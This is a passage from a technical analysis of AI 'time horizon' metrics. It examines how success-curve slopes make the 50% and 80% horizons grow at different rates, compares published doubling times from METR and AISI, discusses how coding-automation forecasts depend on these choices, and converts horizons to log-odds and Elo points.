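The same formula applies to other success levels, with that level's log-odds in place of ln 4. The log-odds of 99% are 3.3 times those of 80%, so the difference in growth rate, in doublings per year, between the 50% and 99% horizons is 3.3 times the difference between the 50% and 80% horizons.

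METR expects horizons at higher success levels to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but this depends on the 50% and 80% horizons having nearly equal doubling times. The expectation is reasonable for 2019–2025, when Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, which imply 197 days at 99%. But if the doubling times were 4 months at 50% and 4.5 months at 80%, the 99% horizon would take 6.3 months to double.

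### How far the 80% horizon lags behind

With a constant slope, the 80% horizon follows the same path as the 50% horizon after a delay. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(h50/h80), which equals 1.386/b.

| Slope per doubling (b) | h50 / h80 | Lag in doublings | Lag if horizons double every 4 months | Lag if they double every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 5.5 months | 9.7 months |
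| 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 9.2 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 0.4 | 11 | 3.5 | 14 months | 24 months |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. METR's January 2026 estimates put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 121 minutes for o3, released that April. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 therefore falls between the 50% horizons of the best models from about a year earlier. Calculating the lag from Opus 4.6's slope of 0.41 and a four-month doubling time gives 13.5 months.

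### A year in which the curve flattens

Suppose that in one year the best model's 50% horizon grows from 60 to 480 minutes while β falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The 50% horizon has doubled three times, once every four months. The term 2/β has risen from 2 to 3.33, so the 80% horizon has doubled only 1.67 times.

| Success level | Horizon at the start | Horizon a year later | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
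| 20% | 4 hours | 81 hours | 2.8 months |
| 50% | 60 min | 480 min | 4.0 months |
| 80% | 15 min | 48 min | 7.2 months |
| 90% | 6.7 min | 12 min | 14 months |
| 95% | 3.2 min | 3.5 min | 71 months |
| 99% | 36 s | 14 s | shrinks |

The growth that this pair of curves shows over the year depends on the success rate chosen. The 20% horizon grew twentyfold, while the 99% horizon got shorter.

The curves cross where the log-odds are equal:

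1.0 × (ln 60 − ln t) = 0.6 × (ln 480 − ln t)

The solution is t = 2.7 minutes, where both models succeed 96% of the time. On shorter tasks, the new model is supposedly less reliable than the old one.

A shrinking 99% horizon and curves that cross at a few minutes are reasons to suspect the fit. A model that has become far better at eight-hour projects could have become worse at ten-second ones, but a flatter fitted line would produce the same result without any such decline. A few failures on easy tasks, or errors in the human times, are enough to flatten the line. The straight line then extends the error to very short tasks, where little data constrains the fit.

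The raw results on short tasks do not show newer models getting worse. On SWAA, whose tasks take people at most 30 seconds, Kwa and colleagues report success rates of 40% for GPT-2, 95% for the GPT-3.5 substitute, 97–100% for the versions of GPT-4, and 100% for o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the newer models' scores are too close to 100% to rule out a small decline. In the example, success on ten-second tasks falls from 99.7% to 99.2%, and an evaluator would need about 2,800 independent tasks to detect that drop reliably, while SWAA has 66.

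Zhao's fits on TH1.1 show the same pattern. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, released six months later, the 50% horizon grows from 241 to 664 minutes and the 80% horizon from 42 to 68 minutes. The implied 99% horizon falls from about 45 seconds to about 21, and the curves cross at about nine minutes. An analyst who doubts the crossing can compare the two models' pass rates on tasks shorter than nine minutes without fitting a curve.

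### Published doubling times at 50% and 80%

Few sources report doubling times at both the 50% and 80% levels. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, mainly uses the 80% horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives one trend for AISI's own cybersecurity tasks and another fitted to METR's data.

| Source | Tasks | Period | 50% | 80% |
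| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues | TH1.0 | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 204 days |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days | |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days | |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | |
| AISI | METR's data | since late 2024 | | 4.2 months (128 days) |
| AISI, November 2025 | AISI's cyber suite | not stated | 8 months | 8 months |
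| AISI, February 2026 | AISI's cyber suite | since late 2024 | | 4.7 months (143 days) |

METR's 89-day doubling time for the 50% horizon and AISI's 128-day doubling time for the 80% horizon cover different periods and models, so the difference between them doesn't establish that reliability is falling behind. If they were comparable, they would imply that the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon grows by a factor of 2.4 every year. METR's figure starts with models from early 2024 and ends with Claude Opus 4.5, while AISI's starts with o1-preview and runs into 2026. METR's figure also predates the March 2026 correction.

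Doubling times depend more on the tasks and period chosen than on whether the success level is 50% or 80%. On TH1.0 alone, the doubling time at 50% falls from 165 days to 109 when the trend starts in 2024 instead of 2023. AISI's estimate of the doubling time on its own suite fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February, and the 8-month estimate was the same at both success levels.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source projects, shows how much the time scale matters. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on it, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the 50% horizon grew sixfold on their tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench times are annotators' guesses, which were far too short for easy fixes. Four fixes rated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 33 minutes on average,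 compared with a nominal time of 3.9 minutes. Underestimating the times for easy tasks stretches the time scale, so the same improvement covers more doublings.

For a fair comparison, the 50% and 80% doubling times must come from the same models, task suite and fit. Most rows below are rough because they use only the first and last models' horizons. The last row comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons.

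| Models | Suite and fit | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1.0, METR | 6.4 months | 6.4 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0, METR | 5.6 months | 6.7 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, METR, uncorrected | 4.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Ten models, April 2025 to February 2026 | TH1.1, Zhao | about 4 months | about 6 months |

Whether the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate depends on which model ends the series, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or Opus 4.5, even though the two came out within a week of each other. In the later comparisons, the 80% horizon grows more slowly, which is equivalent to the newest models having flatter fitted curves. The curves may be flatter because of the limits of the suite.

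If so, one growth rate is too high and the other too low. Using METR's noise-corrected horizons for Opus 4.6, and raising GPT-4's 80% horizon by 20% but not its 50% horizon, gives doubling times of 4.9 and 5.2 months for the GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 row. This removes almost all of the difference between the two rates, but the correction is very uncertain and GPT-4's horizons still include the old penalty on steep curves.

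AISI's cyber suite does not show whether slopes are drifting either. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt. AISI acknowledges that its tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability would fall beyond that length, so the slope is unknown. AISI can calculate horizons for these models only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates are too high. The limit probably steepens the curves of models that run out of tokens on long tasks, so a model that uses fewer tokens could get a flatter curve for that reason alone.

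The doubling time of 4.7 months is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend, and AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

### Forecasts that use the 80% horizon

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will automate coding partly by estimating the 80% horizon it would need. In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when an AI would code better, faster and more cheaply than a leading company's best engineers. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months.

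They based that doubling time mostly on trends at 50%, after noting that the trend at 80% was about the same over 2019–2025. The forecast therefore assumes a constant slope. They also considered the SWE-bench trend, which is very fast partly because of the stretched time scale.

At 4.5 months per doubling, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes grows to a working month of 167 hours in about 42 months. The same model's 50% horizon of 59 minutes reaches that length in about 33 months. The nine-month difference corresponds to the lag in the table above, and it stays the same however distant the target is, as long as growth is exponential and the slope is constant.

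Faster-than-exponential growth shortens the lag between the 50% and 80% horizons. In one of Lifland and Jurkovic's scenarios, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a slope of 0.6, the lag starts at about ten months and falls to about four months after ten doublings. This helps explain why, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the choice between typical and marginal horizons moves dates by 1.7 years under exponential growth and 0.9 years under faster-than-exponential growth.

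A change of slope can delay an 80% milestone in two ways. If slopes flatten once, from 0.6 to 0.4, the 80% horizon loses 1.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, this delays the milestone by less than five months, and growth then continues at the old rate. If slopes keep flattening, the 80% horizon grows more slowly. Starting from 0.6, a 10% fall in a year lengthens that year's doubling time at 80% from 4 months to 4.4. To stop the 80% horizon growing, the slope would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.26 within the year.

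These delays are similar in size to the revisions forecasters make for other reasons. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. That is a change of 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month doubling time. Someone who mistakenly compared his requirement with METR's 50% horizons would be too optimistic by 2.3 doublings at a slope of 0.6, and by 3.5 at a slope of 0.4.

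A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses an 80% doubling time of 125 days, from METR's shared-slope fit, to project a one-month 80% horizon in February 2029. With a shared slope, the 50% horizon must also double every 125 days. METR's fit gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 96 minutes, so the date follows only if a month means about 730 hours, counting day and night. With the 167-hour working month that Kwa and colleagues use, the same trend reaches one month in May 2028. Here the definition of a month shifts the date about as much as the gap between 50% and 80%, which shifts it by ten months.

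The group's later model predicts that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. On a logistic curve, an infinite 80% horizon means that the curve is flat and stays above 80%, so horizons would grow because the curve flattens.

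This is consistent with the growth identity, which treats the 50% horizon and the slope as separate quantities. The effect of a flatter slope depends on which part of the curve stays fixed. GPT-5's curve on TH1.0 has log-odds of about 4.1 on one-minute tasks and a slope of 0.58. If its success on one-minute tasks stayed the same and the slope fell to 0.3, its 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to about 220 hours and its 80% horizon from 26 minutes to almost nine hours. The 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, but still about 20-fold. Evidence of flattening slopes is bad news for reliability only if success on short tasks falls or the 50% horizon fails to rise.

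The horizon requirement also enters the AI Futures Project's model indirectly. In a later 2026 update, the group explains that horizons set how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder needs. An error in the assumed gap becomes an error in that amount, and the number of months by which this shifts the forecast depends on how fast compute and algorithms improve.

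### From doublings to log-odds and Elo points

Time horizons measure ability in minutes, while many other scales use log-odds or a multiple of them. On METR's curve, doubling a model's 50% horizon without changing the slope, b, raises the model's log-odds of success by b on every task.

The Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players, is log-odds in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Treating each task as an opponent, one doubling of the horizon is worth

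174 × b Elo points

| Slope per doubling (b) | Typical of | Elo points per doubling | Success on a task that was at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 | Office texts rated by workers | 14 | 52% |
| 0.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 | 69 | 60% |
| 0.6 | METR's tasks, 2023–2025 | 104 | 65% |
| 1.3 | Project Euler | 226 | 79% |

At a slope of 0.6, a four-month doubling time corresponds to a gain of 313 points a year, and a seven-month doubling time to a gain of 179.

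The step from 50% to 80% success is 241 Elo points at any slope. The slope matters only when converting those points to task lengths, since the step spans one or two doublings of task length on a steep curve and three or four on a flat one. Elo ratings based on people choosing between two chatbots' answers measure preference, not success at a task, so they are not interchangeable with these points.

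Converting to log-odds can also show whether two doubling times reflect different rates of improvement. METR's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1.0 to 131 days on TH1.1. In Zhao's fits of the two suites, the average slope of four strong models fell from 0.70 to 0.58. Multiplying each slope by the number of doublings per year gives 1.5 units of log-odds a year on TH1.0 and 1.6 on TH1.1. Progress on TH1.1 is therefore 26% faster when measured in horizon doublings, but only about 5% faster in log-odds. The slopes come from only four models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the apparent acceleration between the suites is a change in how many doublings a given improvement in log-odds produces.

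### When two models have different slopes

The conversion breaks down if the models have different slopes. The difference in log-odds between a new model and an old one on a task of length t is

b_new × log₂(h_new / t) − b_old × log₂(h_old / t)

The answer depends on the task unless the slopes are equal, in which case t cancels. The table uses the two models from the worked example, with 50% horizons of 60 and 480 minutes and β values of 1.0 and 0.6.

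| Human time | Old model | New model | New model's lead in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 s | 99.7% | 99.2% | −192 |
| 2.7 min | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| 15 min | 80% | 89% | 120 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 78% | 217 |
| 8 hours | 11% | 50% | 361 |
| 30 hours | 3% | 31% | 453 |

The lead grows by 48 points each time the task length doubles, so no single number of points describes the year's progress, and three doublings of the 50% horizon don't correspond to a fixed Elo gain. The average lead over a test suite depends on the suite's mix of task lengths, and adding long tasks would raise it even if neither model changed.

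The same problem affects attempts to convert METR's horizons to another benchmark's scale. An analyst can fit a line relating models' 50% horizons to their scores on the other benchmark, but using 80% horizons gives a different line unless the models' success curves have equal slopes. Which fit is better depends on the benchmark's tasks. If most of them are easy for the models, the upper part of the success curve is the relevant part.

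### What a shared slope restores

If all models have the same slope, the difference in log-odds between any two models is the same on every task, whatever its length, and their curves never cross. Each model's ability is then a single number, b × log₂ h50, plus an arbitrary constant shared by all models. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores are of this kind, and after rescaling they closely match METR's log horizons.

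These properties follow from the assumption of a shared slope, so a shared-slope fit is not evidence for them. The assumption is that an improvement multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor on a ten-second task as on a ten-hour one. Training that helps mainly with long projects would violate this, as would a fault that affects only easy tasks. The fit would then give an average lead that is too large for short tasks and too small for long ones. The fit predicted well in METR's tests, which is a reason to use it for comparing models but does not show that the true slopes are equal.

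Each doubling of the time horizon is worth a fixed number of Elo points only if the success curve is also a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models use one slope for all AI models but let the curve bend, so one AI model's lead over another is the same on every task, while the value of a doubling changes along the time scale. For example, if the slope is 0.1 per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes and 0.7 elsewhere, going from a five-minute horizon to a ten-minute one is worth 17 Elo points, and going from two hours to four is worth 122.
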